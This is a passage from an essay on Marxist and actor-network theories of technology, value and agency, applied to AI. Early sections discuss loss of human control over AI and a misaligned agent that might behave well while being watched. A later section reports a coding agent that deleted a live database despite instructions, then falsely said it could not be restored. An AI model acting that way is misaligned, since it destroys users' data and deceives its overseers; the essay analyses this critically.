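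*Normativity and Productivism* (2026), a study of AI sign language tools for Deaf people, reconnects Ellul's ideas with Marx's. It argues that the pursuit of capital accumulation determines what counts as efficient, because people become costs to reduce or sources of surplus value. This fills a gap in Ellul's comparison of 3 and 4, which doesn't explain who chooses the quantity to measure, but it abandons his claim that technique would rule in the same way without capital.

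Some writing on AI safety describes mechanisms very like Winner's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies and armies handing over more and more decisions to AI because rivals who do so move faster. They then need still more AI to keep up, and eventually cannot remove it from markets or defense without risking collapse. They lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", much as the herders lost their way of life. Belief that technological change is inevitable can speed this up. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people's belief that technology drives history "has real consequences", even if it is false.

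None of this requires a machine with goals of its own. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports a distinction between passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, and active loss, in which an AI system's behavior undermines their control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly treats the inability to set or reset goals separately from goal misalignment. Ellul and Winner help explain passive loss. They show how it can happen without anyone meaning harm, and Ellul gives reasons to expect it under public ownership too. They provide no evidence for Christiano's fear that training gives a model a goal nobody intended.

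Ellul and Winner make it harder to hold that every harm from technology carries out somebody's purpose. Nobody wanted the Skolt herders to become unequal, and it would be odd to say that capital did, even though Marx pictured capital as an automatic subject. The view of technology as an instrument can survive this, because a snowmobile has no purposes. But someone who traces every result of a technology to an owner's will has to explain away much of what Winner describes.

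The two kinds of loss could also make each other worse. A company that cannot work without its AI agents will hesitate to switch them off, even if it suspects they are pursuing the wrong goal. Winner's remedy for dependence, which he called epistemological Luddism, was to disconnect a technology for a while and study what happens, so that people can see what they have come to rely on and decide what to rebuild. This would work well with a snowmobile, which runs the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, but a misaligned agent that learned of the experiment might behave well until it was over.

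## Workerists and value theorists on what machines can do, 1961–2019

Noble showed that managers' wish for control helped decide how machine tools developed. In Italy in 1961, Raniero Panzieri had already made the bolder claim that capital had shaped the development of machinery as a whole. Panzieri (1921–64) had sat on the Central Committee of the Italian Socialist Party before he fell out with its leaders, moved to Turin and helped found the journal *Quaderni Rossi* (Red Notebooks). He and his successors became known as workerists because they studied capitalism from the standpoint of workers' struggles in the factory. *Capitalist Technology and Capitalist Planning*, a history of the movement, reports that the group began by reading the chapters of *Capital* on machinery.

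### Panzieri against neutral technology

At the time, most Italian Marxists thought that technical progress was rational in itself and that capitalists merely misused it. Panzieri called these writers objectivists. One of them praised methods-time measurement, which sets a standard time for each movement of a worker's hands, because it at least obliged technicians to study methods. They also expected that work would be split into tiny operations only temporarily, and that automation would later recombine these operations into responsible jobs.

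Panzieri (1961), in *The Capitalist Use of Machinery*, began his reply with Marx's account of cooperation. Workers sell their capacity to work individually and start to cooperate only inside the factory, when their time already belongs to the owner, so their collective power looks like his. While production depended on craft skill, workers could disrupt it by being uncooperative. Machinery gave the owner a framework that did not depend on their skill, and he could plan everyone's day around it. Panzieri concluded that capital "has determined technological development", and that the owner's despotism in the factory consists in his planning.

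He therefore saw nothing socialist in planning as such, and he denied that any hidden tendency in technology would bring capitalism down. But he noticed that a plant with continuous-flow production is fragile. If one group of workers falls short of the plan's forecast, the whole plant suffers, so he put his hopes in workers' insubordination.

Panzieri's claim is too sweeping, since the same numerically controlled tools that removed skill in large plants added to it in some small shops. It also makes the instrument view stricter by holding that a machine is built from the start to serve one side. Yet his own example shows a gap between an owner's plan and what happens on the shop floor. In a car plant in 1961, only people could cause such a gap, and he had no reason to ask whether a machine might. A machine's design shows what its designer wanted, which may differ from what the machine does.

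### Virno and Negri on the general intellect

Later workerists made refusal the center of their politics. Mario Tronti wrote of a "strategy of refusal", and Antonio Negri, a professor in Padua, wrote on working-class sabotage and went to prison in 1979 on charges he denied. As assembly lines gave way to services, software and flexible production, which these writers called post-Fordism, Negri and the philosopher Paolo Virno reinterpreted Marx's 1858 phrase "the general intellect".

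Virno objected that Marx had identified the general intellect entirely with machinery. He thought that much of it exists only while people talk, imagine, judge and work together. When nurses on a ward decide between them which patient cannot wait, they draw on shared knowledge that nobody has built into a machine. In this sense the general intellect is living labor. (*On the origins of Marx's general intellect* accuses such theorists of political amnesia, because British socialists had written about mental labor in the 1820s.)

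Negri (2024), in *The Appropriation of Fixed Capital*, the text of a 2017 talk, took the idea further. In manufacture, he said, each craftsman had his own knowledge. In large-scale industry the managers took it over, and now it has spread among everyone who works with digital tools. He argued that workers carry fixed capital in their brains and increasingly organize their own cooperation, so they could take back the means of production. He relied on Marx's remark that fixed capital becomes "man himself". In the notebooks, this remark is about people who become more productive by using their free time to develop their abilities. It supports the idea that knowledge can reside in people, but not that they are already escaping capital's control.

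Negri's example of an algorithm was PageRank, which Google used to order search results. It ranks a page by the number of links to it, giving more weight to links from highly ranked pages. The program thus continually collects the judgments that millions of people make when they choose what to link to. Negri said that "without living labour, there is no algorithm," and that such a machine seems intelligent but is not, because it only absorbs human intelligence.

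That is a good account of PageRank, which would have nothing to rank if people stopped making links. It fits other programs less well. Later in 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. People wrote the program and the rules, but it learned from no human games. A language model does learn from human writing, but it continues to work after the writers and raters have stopped.

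Steinhoff (2019), in *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour*, tested Negri's political claim among people who build AI, where it ought to be strongest. He interviewed workers and managers in the industry and studied how they process data, build models and deploy them. He found that capital still controlled the work and that the industry was automating parts of it. He concluded that capital was becoming more independent of labor, and that theorists like Negri had mistaken labor's obsolescence for autonomy.

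Some writers still defend the older position. Karakilic (2022) argues in *Why do humans remain central to the knowledge work in the age of robots* that the main source of value and wealth is a practical, living knowledge, which he calls by the Greek word *mêtis*, and that machines cannot crystallize it. This is partly a prediction about what machines will be able to do, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 count against any broad version of it. A narrower version, about skills like a nurse's tact or a machinist's feel for a bad cut, may last longer.

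### Heinrich's objection

Virno admitted that the tendency Marx described in the Fragment had been realized without freeing anyone. He took this as a new historical situation that called for a new theory. Heinrich thinks Marx had already explained this situation in *Capital*, and that Virno and Negri built on a draft whose mistakes Marx later corrected.

When Marx wrote the Fragment, he had not yet clearly separated concrete labor from abstract labor. Concrete labor is work of a particular kind, such as spinning, and abstract labor is the same work considered only as a share of society's total labor. Only abstract labor counts as value. Once Marx had made this distinction, he could no longer infer from the shrinking need for spinners that value was breaking down. At the time of the Fragment, he had also not yet worked out how cheaper food and clothing increase profit. If a worker's daily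 necessities take four hours to produce instead of six, the owner gains two hours of unpaid labor from the same working day. In *Capital*, the separation of science from the worker therefore strengthens capital.

Heinrich's argument is convincing as a reading of Marx, but it cannot settle what is true of software, since a draft may contain a good idea that its author later dropped. Virno could stop relying on the Fragment as an authority and still hold that shared knowledge exists mainly in conversation and cooperation. Whether it exists only there depends on what machines can do, which a closer reading of Marx cannot establish.

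### A Chinese reply to Virno

Chen Junkun, a Marxist at Fudan University in Shanghai, criticizes Virno for treating knowledge as dead once it takes the form of a thing. Chen's article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence* (2025), appeared in English in March 2026. Chen points out that the machine Marx describes has skill and strength and is itself the virtuoso. Chen calls the knowledge in a machine "living" and active because it operates by itself, and compares it with value, which people create but which Marx described as an automatic subject.

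Chen adds that intelligent machines now reproduce the activities that Virno reserved for people, such as using language. In Chen's view, the general intellect began as a human capacity but does not belong to humans alone. Chen sees AI as its latest form, one that might become a subject distinct from humans.

The reading of Marx is weak, because the soul he attributed to the machine consisted of mechanical laws, and a water mill also operates itself. The point about language is much stronger and does not depend on Marx. If Virno defines living intelligence by a list of activities, and a machine comes to perform them, he must either change the list or accept that the machine has living intelligence.

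But Chen then gives two reasons why it may be premature to discuss whether AI is a subject. People have bodies, which Chen regards as the basis of their power to own things, and intelligent behavior may not amount to real intelligence, as Searle argued with his Chinese room. Chen holds that what opposes the worker is capital's possession of the machine. These two reasons cast doubt on whether AI can think or have legal standing, but they do not settle whether it can have goals, because an agent with no body and no understanding could still work steadily toward a result.

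### Caffentzis on why machines cannot create value

The American philosopher George Caffentzis shared the workerists' interest in refusal but disagreed with Negri about value. In a 1997 essay included in *En letras de sangre y fuego*, a Spanish edition of his work, he defended Marx against forecasts that automation would soon end wage labor. He noted that between 1970 and 1993 the number of nonfarm wage workers in the United States rose from about 69 million to 107 million, and their average week grew from 38.3 to 39.3 hours. These figures are evidence against the forecasts, but they don't establish where value comes from.

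His argument about value starts from Marx's spinner, whose concrete labor passes on the machine's value while her abstract labor adds new value. Because the machine contributes to the concrete labor but not the abstract labor, it can pass on only the value it loses.

This holds even for a perfect machine. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz joked that people who sought perpetual motion hoped to make money out of nothing, because work is money. Physics ruled such machines out, but Caffentzis points out that, for Marx, a perpetual-motion machine would create no value even if it existed. It would cost nothing to run or replace, so it would have no value to pass on, and it could enrich its owner only by making its products cheaper to produce. An alchemist who could turn steel into gold would have a similar problem, because gold would soon be cheap.

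Caffentzis uses Marx's theory of how profits even out to answer the obvious counterexample, a firm that has no workers and still makes a profit. Suppose two owners each invest £100 and use it all up in a year. One spends everything on machines and materials. The other spends £50 on these and £50 on wages, and the workers produce £20 of surplus value. If competition gives both owners the same rate of profit, each sells his product for £110. The automated firm's product has a value of only £100, so £10 of its price comes from surplus value that the other firm's workers created. On this theory, highly automated industries depend on many workers elsewhere, and an economy with no workers at all would have no profit to share.

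The arithmetic works only if the workers produced the whole £20, which is the point in dispute. Someone who credits the machines with half of it can explain the same prices without any transfer. The example shows that Marx's theory is compatible with profitable automated firms, but it is not independent evidence that the theory is true.

Caffentzis is unusually frank in saying that Marx also had political reasons for denying that machines create value. Marx could have said that machines create value and that this value belongs to society, as some later critics of capitalism did. But in the 1860s mill owners were telling workers that machines would make them unnecessary, and some socialists thought strikes for higher wages were useless. If only labor creates value, capital can never do without workers, and owners who answer a strike with machinery endanger their average rate of profit. This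 message was encouraging for trade unionists, which gave Marx a reason to want the theory to be true.

Marx knew only simple machines and heat engines. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and showed that a single universal version could carry out any calculation a person can do by following rules. Caffentzis accepts that workers who follow rules are, in this respect, Turing machines, so no skill that can be written down as rules can explain why only human labor creates value. His explanation is that workers can refuse, like Herman Melville's clerk Bartleby, whose words he quotes at the start of this part of the essay: he would "prefer not to". An owner has to win or force workers' cooperation every day, and has no such struggle with a loom.

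In *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, Ian Wright (2021) instead appeals to a special human ability to defend the claim that human labor is the ultimate cause of profit. In a letter replying to his critics, he explains that humans have universal causal powers, while each machine has particular ones. He argues that even if robot taxis learned to notice new market opportunities, people would still be the ones to reprogram them, replace them or invent something better. A machine that could do all these things would therefore refute his theory.

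### Kjøsen's machine worker

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), written with Nick Dyer-Witheford and James Steinhoff, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, a Marxist media scholar in Canada, accepted that existing AI is fixed capital and creates no value. He asked whether this would still be true of artificial general intelligence, a machine that could learn any job a person can.

Marx defined labor power as the mental and physical capabilities that a person uses to produce something useful. These capabilities are versatile, so a weaver can learn to bake, whereas a loom can only weave. Kjøsen argued that a machine with general intelligence would share this versatility and would therefore have labor power in Marx's sense. Marx had assumed that only humans have labor power, but his theory of value gives no reason why this must be so, because value depends on a social relation rather than on the worker's species.

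To create value as a worker does, an intelligent machine would need more than ability. It would also have to sell its own labor power. A wage worker is free in two senses, since she may sell her labor power for a limited time and has nothing else to live on. A company that owned an intelligent machine outright would be more like a slave owner than an employer. If machines met both conditions, capitalism could in principle continue without human workers.

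Kjøsen's argument follows well from Marx's definitions, but it leaves open whether a machine could need a wage. A weaver takes a job because she must eat. A machine might have to pay for electricity and chips, but that would pressure it to work only if it had some reason to keep running.

### Value and goals

None of this settles whether a machine can have goals, as the examples of a slave, an ox and a free artisan show. Marx wrote that a slave owner buys his worker as he buys his horse, and Marxists still disagree about whether slaves who grew cotton for the world market created value. Whichever side is right, the slave may be planning an escape. An ox, like Marx's willful horse, may pull toward water when the driver wants it to plough. An artisan creates value when she weaves a blanket to sell but not when she weaves the same blanket for her own bed, though she follows the same design with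 the same care.

The two questions are also separate for an AI agent. If a court freed Kjøsen's intelligent machine and it hired itself out, on his account it would begin to create value, although its weights and goals had not changed. If the company instead kept the machine and retrained it to pursue something else, its goals would change, but it would still be fixed capital.

Caffentzis holds that a creator of value must be able to refuse work, and Kjøsen that it must be able to sell its labor power. Something with no goals could hardly do either, so on both accounts a creator of value probably needs goals. But having goals is not enough to create value, since a stubborn ox has goals and creates no value in Marx's sense. Marxists can therefore be right that AI creates no value even if an AI system works against its owner.

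## Marxists against Latour and the new materialists on nonhuman agency, 1986–2026

In the 1980s, while some Marxists argued over whether a machine could create value, the Paris sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour and the British sociologist John Law developed actor-network theory. They argued that machines, animals and even doors could act, so they treated people and things alike as actors in a network and studied how these come to depend on one another. To many Marxists this looks like the error Marx called fetishism, which McCarthy sums up in *Objects in Motion* as misrecognizing "the power of people as the power of objects".

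### The scallops of Saint-Brieuc Bay

Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, studied an attempt to farm scallops in Brittany. Year-round dredging had nearly wiped out the stock at Brest, and starfish and a series of hard winters had added to the losses. Saint-Brieuc Bay had fared better, though catches were falling there too. Its scallops lose their coral (the roe) in spring and summer, and fishermen believed that customers wanted scallops with coral, so the boats stayed in port for half the year.

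Three marine researchers had seen a possible solution in Japan. Farmers there hung lines of fine net bags in the sea, and scallop larvae attached to supports inside the bags, where predators could not reach them. The farmers later sowed the young scallops on the seabed and harvested them after two or three years. Nobody knew whether larvae of the French species attached to anything, since fishermen had only seen the adults.

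Callon calls what the researchers did next translation and divides it into four steps. In the first, problematization, they defined the problem so that everyone needed them. The fishermen wanted a future income, other scientists wanted knowledge, and the scallops "wanted" to survive, all of which supposedly depended on whether the larvae attach. In the second, *interessement*, they put something between their intended allies and whatever might draw those allies away. The net bags kept out starfish, and the researchers showed the fishermen graphs of the declining stock to shift their attention from this season's catch.

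In the third step, enrolment, the researchers worked out terms on which each party would play its part. They learned that more larvae attached in the inner bay, where the currents were weaker, and that straw and broom made poor supports because water could not flow through them. Fellow scientists accepted the results on condition that the three researchers credited earlier work. The fishermen's representatives agreed to everything without discussion. In the last step, mobilization, a few individuals represented many. About a hundred larvae had attached, and on that basis the researchers told a meeting in Brest in November 1974 that the species attaches. Callon compares counting larvae to counting ballots, because both let someone speak for a silent population.

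The plan then failed. In later years the bags stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen took the first year's scallops, which had been growing in a protected part of the bay. Callon calls both the larvae and the fishermen dissidents who disowned their representatives. He uses the same word for both because his rule of "generalized symmetry" requires a sociologist to describe nature and society in one vocabulary, so as not to decide in advance which of them explains the outcome.

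The rule has some merit, because an account that mentioned only money and prestige would leave out the empty bags. But larvae that drift past a net in a strong current have not refused anything, and the word "refuse" adds nothing to the evidence about them. Callon partly concedes this when he writes that the scallops want to survive "no matter what mechanisms explain this impulse". He treats the motives of the fishermen and scientists in the same way. He sets aside what the larvae aim at, if anything, and his method does not require an answer.

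### The door-closer

Latour's best-known example began with a note he saw on a door in Paris one freezing February, which said that the automatic door-closer was on strike and begged people, for God's sake, to keep the door closed. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992), he works out what each part of such a door does by imagining what others would have to do without it. Without a door, visitors would have to break through the wall and rebuild it behind them. With a hinged door, they only have to push. Latour calls this transfer of work to a thing, or to another person, delegation.

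Visitors forget to close doors, so the building could hire a porter, but a porter costs money and may wander off. A strong spring is always there, but it slams the door and gives slow visitors a bloody nose. Latour uses the term "prescription" for the behavior a device imposes on its users. A hydraulic piston closes the door gently with energy stored from each visitor's push, but it keeps out anyone too weak to push hard, such as his grandmother and his small nephews. He borrows from Winner the point that a design can discriminate between people.

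Latour uses "actant" for "anything that acts", and he notes that this has nothing to do with the usual sociological contrast between action and mere behavior. Agency in his theory therefore means making a difference to what others do. A defender of the instrument view can grant every machine agency in this least demanding sense, because nobody doubts that instruments have effects.

Latour also does not think that machines have escaped human control. He dismisses the "autonomous" power of technology, which Ellul wrote about, as a cliché of moralists who overlook how many people it takes to keep a machine running. The devices he describes carry out part of someone's plan while other people resist it, and they often fail. For example, he got a mechanic to disconnect the sensor that made him wear his seat belt. In Berlin, locksmiths made a key that tenants could take back only after relocking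 the door, but a tenant could get around this by turning the key while the door was open.

### Activity in matter itself

The new materialists, a loose group of philosophers writing since the 1990s, make a stronger claim. The political theorist Choat says they share a renewed interest in natural science, a new idea of agency, and a "flat" ontology, in which no kind of being ranks above the others. In his reading, all three rest on a belief that matter is active and creative.

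Karen Barad, who trained as a physicist, starts from quantum experiments in which light behaves as a wave or as particles depending on the apparatus. Barad concludes that things get their boundaries from what Barad calls "intra-actions", rather than existing first and then interacting. In Barad's account, agency also arises in intra-actions and belongs to no one beforehand. Rosi Braidotti focuses more on life. *Smart Matter and the Thinking Body* (Levant, 2017) quotes her view that matter, including the human body, is "intelligent and self-organizing".

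In the first chapter of *Vibrant Matter* (Bennett, 2010), Jane Bennett extends vitality to things usually considered lifeless, including a dead rat, a plastic cap and a spool of thread. In a passage that Critical Posthumanism quotes, she describes things as "quasi agents or forces with trajectories, propensities, or tendencies of their own". Her motive is partly ecological, since she suspects that people who think of matter as dead find it easier to ruin the earth. *How Vital is Nature?* draws on Marx's 1844 manuscripts to object that appreciating nature's vitality is not enough, because human society is undermining it.

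Bennett's most persuasive case is the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Overloaded power lines sagged into trees in Ohio, an alarm program failed, and a deregulated market had encouraged companies to send power over long distances. She concluded that no single part had caused the blackout and that we should be slow to blame any one party. The lines did tend to sag, since metal expands when it heats up, but this tendency was not a goal, because the lines would not have looked for another way to reach the ground if someone had cut down the trees.

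### Dead labor, sentience and blame

In "The Nature of Things" (2004), the geographers Scott Kirsch and Don Mitchell answered actor-network theory with Marx's idea of dead labor. They argued that a door-closer acts on visitors because people put work into it under particular social relations. Following the links in a network shows that a thing matters but does not explain why the network took that form or who benefits from it.

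Latour's own story supports his Marxist critics. He mentions that door-closers put thousands of porters out of work, and that two centuries of capitalism have not fully solved the problem of making a badly paid young man do a dull job reliably. Ure recommended self-acting mules to mill owners for much the same reason. Yet Latour treats the porter's unreliability as one more design problem, and he teases sociologists for always siding with deskilled workers against machines. Callon's study has a similar gap. He includes only the actors mentioned by the three researchers, who thought of the fishermen as interchangeable. Readers therefore never learn who owned the boats or who was in debt, which might help explain why the fishermen raided the scallops at Christmas, when they are most expensive.

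The larvae are harder for Kirsch and Mitchell to explain. People made the net bags, but no past labor made wild larvae attach to them in one year and drift past in the next. The researchers had to experiment to find out what the larvae would do.

In *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (2017), the Swedish anthropologist Alf Hornborg accepts that things have effects but objects to calling this agency. He wants to keep subjects separate from objects, and sentient beings separate from things that feel nothing, because he thinks we need these distinctions to expose exploitation on a world scale. This seems a sensible way to talk about doors, since Latour could describe every effect of a door-closer without calling it agency. It is less helpful for AI, because a chess program finds its way to checkmate whether or not it feels anything, and nobody has a reliable test for whether it does.

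Hornborg also criticizes Marxists for never extending fetishism to technology itself, and credits Latour with the kind of perspective needed to do so, according to the abstract in Theory, Culture & Society's *Alf Hornborg on Technology as Fetish*. He argues that Marxists have attributed the power of machines to their own properties and the ingenuity behind them, when machines also depend on prices and exchange rates. A tractor is useless to a farmer who cannot afford diesel. This is a useful correction, but the price of diesel does not explain which way a tractor turns once it has fuel.

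The historian Andreas Malm is more concerned with blame. In an earlier book, *Fossil Capital*, he showed that British cotton manufacturers turned to steam while water power was still cheaper, largely because steam engines let them build mills in towns, where they could easily find and replace workers. The intentions were the owners', even though the coal had enormous consequences. In *The Progress of This Storm*, Malm (2018) argues that resisting the fossil economy requires a theory that gives humans an agency nothing else has. The socialist activist Cu Unjieng (2018), in *New materialism*, reports that Malm allows agency to human collectives as well as individuals, even if they often have little of it. Cu Unjieng would settle for less than Malm, and thinks new materialists need only admit that any agency things have differs in kind and degree from ours.

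Not all Marxists welcomed Malm's book. Viewpoint Magazine complained that he turns unresolved problems into pairs of opposites and demands a choice, and *Crossing a twister* called his separation of society from nature a relapse into the kind of materialism that Marx had criticized. Malm's argument is also weak because, although a movement may need to know whom to oppose, this need is not evidence that only humans have intentions. In other cases, we hold people responsible without assuming that only humans have intentions. For example, if a dog bites a postman, a court may make the owner pay without finding that the dog had no intentions.

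Alex Levant offers the most developed alternative. He draws on Ilyenkov's concept of the thinking body and on activity theory, a tradition from Soviet psychology that studies people through the shared activities they take part in. For Levant, what looks like the agency of an object is human activity that has taken the form of a thing. Latour remarked that neither people nor guns kill, because responsibility belongs to all the actants together. Levant replies that responsibility belongs to the communities that make guns available and to whatever else in their way of life leads to shootings, and not to the gun. This is better than either Latour's answer or the gun lobby's, because it looks beyond the person who fired without holding the gun responsible.

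Levant also argues that the new materialists are wrong to target humans as the center of the world, because capital already occupies that place. He suspects that when they see matter as alive and clever, they are attributing to objects what belongs to commodities. He compares capital to Frankenstein's monster, a human creation that comes to dominate its makers. The comparison fits his argument poorly, because the creature in the novel has wishes that Frankenstein never gave it. In 2025, Levant applied his argument to the fear of AI.

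His account suits guns and door-closers, which do nothing surprising once we know how people make and use them. It explains less about things whose behavior their makers have to discover. A language model belongs partly to both groups. It is a product of labor, like the door-closer, but its developers learn much of what it does by putting it in a situation and watching, as Callon's researchers did with larvae.

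### Latour on the critic of fetishes

Hornborg notes that Marxists regard the concept of fetishism as emancipatory, while their opponents find it condescending. Latour explains the opponents' reaction in *Why Has Critique Run Out of Steam?* (Latour, 2004). He writes that the critic contradicts believers twice. Suppose a woman says that a statue of a saint helped her. The critic first tells her that the statue does nothing and is only a blank screen for her wishes. When she concludes that the power must be her own, the critic tells her that her class, or some other force she cannot see, determines what she does. The critic thus denies power to the objects she believes in and attributes it to other things that he never examines in the same way.

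This fairly describes some critics, but it fits Marx badly. Marx thought commodities had real power over their producers, and he spent much of *Capital* examining how that power works. Latour's complaint is stronger against a writer who attributes whatever a machine does to "capital" and leaves out the steps, because that explanation is too general to account for any particular effect.

Other replies concern the definition of "agency". If Malm requires human intention for agency, he rules out every door, storm and program by definition. Latour settles the matter the other way, also by definition, because he counts anything that has effects as an agent. Crowley, in *Accidental Agents*, describes the result as a stand-off over whether humans alone have agency, by virtue of conscious intention and a sovereign will. Neither definition covers the cases in between, such as an animal or a program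 that adjusts its behavior to reach some result.

*Why the Turn to Matter Matters* defends the new materialists against the charge that they weaken criticism of capitalism by putting everything on one level, and argues that their critics misdescribe them. The geographer Castree had earlier tried to combine Marxism with a form of actor-network theory in *False antitheses?* (2002), to bring more actors into a Marxist account of nature while still criticizing capitalism. The two theories can be combined because they mostly answer different questions. For example, a historian could ask both who owned the scallop boats and why the bags were empty.

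Fox (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Black Hole of Capitalism*, shows how close new materialists and Marxists can come on AI. He writes as a new materialist and faults Marxists for putting humans at the center. He holds that matter has capacities only in relation to other matter, so we cannot know what AI can do until we know what it is connected to. After examining AI in finance, medicine, commerce and manufacturing, he concludes that its main social significance is to help capital accumulate, which most Marxists would accept. They would also agree that nobody intends the overall result, but they would dispute his explanation. He describes supply and demand as "more-than-human" forces that work independently of anyone's intentions, which to a Marxist is a clear case of fetishism.

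### An agent that deleted a database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, which was false, and when he asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had panicked. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began to separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

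Actor-network theory is good at describing how this happened. Lemkin's instruction was like the note on the Paris door, a request in words that nothing enforced. The agent also had a working password for the live database, and nothing blocked its command. Replit then did what Latour's locksmiths did in Berlin and added a barrier in place of a rule that users hoped the agent would follow. Fox's point applies too, since the same agent could not have deleted live data without access to it.

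Callon's idea of a spokesman also applies to testing AI agents. A company that calls an agent safe after testing it on a few hundred tasks is using those tasks to speak for millions of later uses, as the three researchers used a few scallops to speak for a whole bay. Callon's story is a reason to ask how the tests resemble the later uses and how they might differ.

But this approach does little to explain why Replit had connected an unreliable agent to live data, which is where a Marxist would begin. Replit sells its agent to people who want software without hiring programmers, and it competes with other companies that do the same, so it had a reason to release the product before adding the barrier. The customer bore the loss. The agent's message about panic shifted blame to an agent that nobody can sue or dismiss. The company's quick announcement of a remedy suggests that it could have provided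 one earlier. Levant would add that the responsibility extends to the whole practice of letting programs act on systems that their users do not understand.

None of this shows whether the agent was pursuing anything when it deleted the data. It may have misread an empty result and tried to repair a nonexistent fault. Training may have rewarded it for making error messages disappear by whatever means. Or the command may have been a slip it would not repeat. Its own explanation is poor evidence, because a model trained on human writing will readily produce the kind of excuse a person would give.

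An engineer could investigate by running the same task many times on copies of the database, changing one thing at a time. If she blocks the delete command and the agent stops and reports the problem, the deletion was probably a slip. If it finds another way to empty the tables, and does so again when she blocks that, it is pursuing some result, and she can vary the task further to learn which. She could also swap in a different model and keep the permissions, the instruction and the company's incentives the same. If only one of the models deletes the data, what that model's training produced is part of the explanation.

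Latour's method of imagining a thing absent comes close to this last test, but he used it to measure what the thing contributes, and a hinge contributes something without aiming at anything. Callon deliberately left open what his actors were like inside. Hornborg and Malm wanted to stop people from blaming things for other people's actions, so they drew a line between humans or sentient beings and everything else before looking at how any particular machine behaves. The engineer's test doesn't require deciding where that line runs, because it would work equally well on a dog that keeps getting into the kitchen.

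## AI as fixed capital, 2018–2026

Marxists who study the AI industry begin with ownership, which an engineer can ignore when testing why an AI agent deleted a database. They ask what kind of capital an AI system is, and what happens to people who live by selling their work when a few companies own these systems.

### AI as infrastructure

In 2016 Andrew Ng, who had led the research group Google Brain, called AI "the new electricity". Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) developed the comparison in *Inhuman Power*. They argued that AI could become what Marx called a general condition of production, something that nearly every business in a given time and place depends on, as factories came to depend on railways and later on electricity. A bakery that buys a mixing machine has an advantage over bakeries that knead by hand, but electric light gives it no advantage because the other bakeries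 have it too. *Inhuman Power* calls AI in this role the "means of cognition", after Marx's means of communication and transport.

Their conclusion was bleak, unlike Ng's cheerful slogan. Six American companies dominated the industry, and governments subsidized it for economic and military reasons. Even the software these companies gave away drew programmers to their platforms. Such an infrastructure would serve its owners, who wanted production to need fewer people.

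Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors were arguing against two groups on the left, according to Khreiche (2020) in *Book Review*. Writers such as Astra Taylor stressed the hidden workers behind supposedly automatic services. Others, such as Aaron Bastani, expected automation to bring luxury for all once people took it out of capitalist hands. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors agreed with Taylor that owners use the threat of automation to intimidate workers, but thought she underestimated the machines. They also thought Bastani's side too readily assumed that a technology built for capital could serve other ends.

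Their forecast had little evidence behind it in 2019, and they admitted that few firms outside the industry had invested much in AI. The evidence is better now. Timcke, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, reports that Anthropic's coding agent reached sales of $1 billion a year within six months of its public launch. He reads the AI boom as a symptom of crisis, because companies are spending enormous sums on equipment although in Marx's theory only labor creates new value. He may be right about profits, but AI could still become infrastructure, as many nineteenth-century railways did even though they ruined their investors.

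In an interview with Justie in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford predicts a "slow tsunami" in which work becomes less secure and workers lose bargaining power, rather than a sudden loss of jobs. Early capitalism drove people off the land and into factories, and he thinks AI may begin the reverse process, in which capital gradually discards the workforce it gathered. Although he starts from a different position, he also welcomes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warnings that AI threatens human existence, so this branch of Marxism does not treat such warnings as a distraction.

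### Automation without a worker to copy

Steinhoff concluded from his interviews that capital rather than labor was gaining autonomy, and he also had a technical reason for thinking so. Engineers who automated a skilled job had usually needed to capture the skill first, as General Electric did when it recorded a machinist's movements on tape. Steinhoff argues that machine learning makes this step unnecessary, and calls the result "automation without codification". His main example is AutoML, software that takes over data scientists' trial-and-error search for a good model design. A company can use it to automate this part of their work without writing down what they know.

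AutoML was a narrow tool, and people still chose the data and the goal. Steinhoff also acknowledged that he had interviewed few people, none of them women or annotators. But coding agents fit his argument better than AutoML did, because they can work on the software that trains their successors.

He asks how many generations of AI built by other AI it would take before their origin in human labor became negligible. Even a distant descendant will always be a product of labor in the sense that people once did the original work. But the more steps separate the machine from those people, the less their work explains its design.

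In 2020 Frank Engster and Phoebe Moore argued that AI is a specifically capitalist mediation. A mediation here connects people's separate activities, as money does when it makes a weaver's work comparable with a baker's. On this view, AI is more than a neutral imitation of the mind that companies happen to own. A model could connect people's activities in this way whether or not it had goals.

### Marx's categories and the parts of a model

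Marx divided capital into constant and variable, and also into fixed and circulating. Circulating capital, such as cotton, returns its value to the owner in a single round of production. Some parts of a language model fit these categories better than others.

| Part | Usual category | Where the fit is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fixed constant capital | Developers often rent them, so they may be another firm's capital |
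| Electricity | Circulating constant capital | Little dispute |
| Engineers' work | Living labor, bought with variable capital | Many engineers also own shares in the company |
| Annotators' work | Living labor, bought with variable capital | A contractor may employ them and sell the labels |
| Training text | Raw material, if the company buys it | Most of the writers received nothing |
| Weights | Fixed constant capital | Copying them costs almost nothing |

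The classification of annotators' wages depends on who employs them, even when the work is the same. If an AI company hires people to label data, their wages are its variable capital. If it buys the labels from a contractor, the wages are the contractor's variable capital, and the labels are material the AI company has bought. Timcke puts the pay of Kenyan annotators at about $2 an hour, whereas Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI, which sells such work, implied a value of $29 billion for the whole company.

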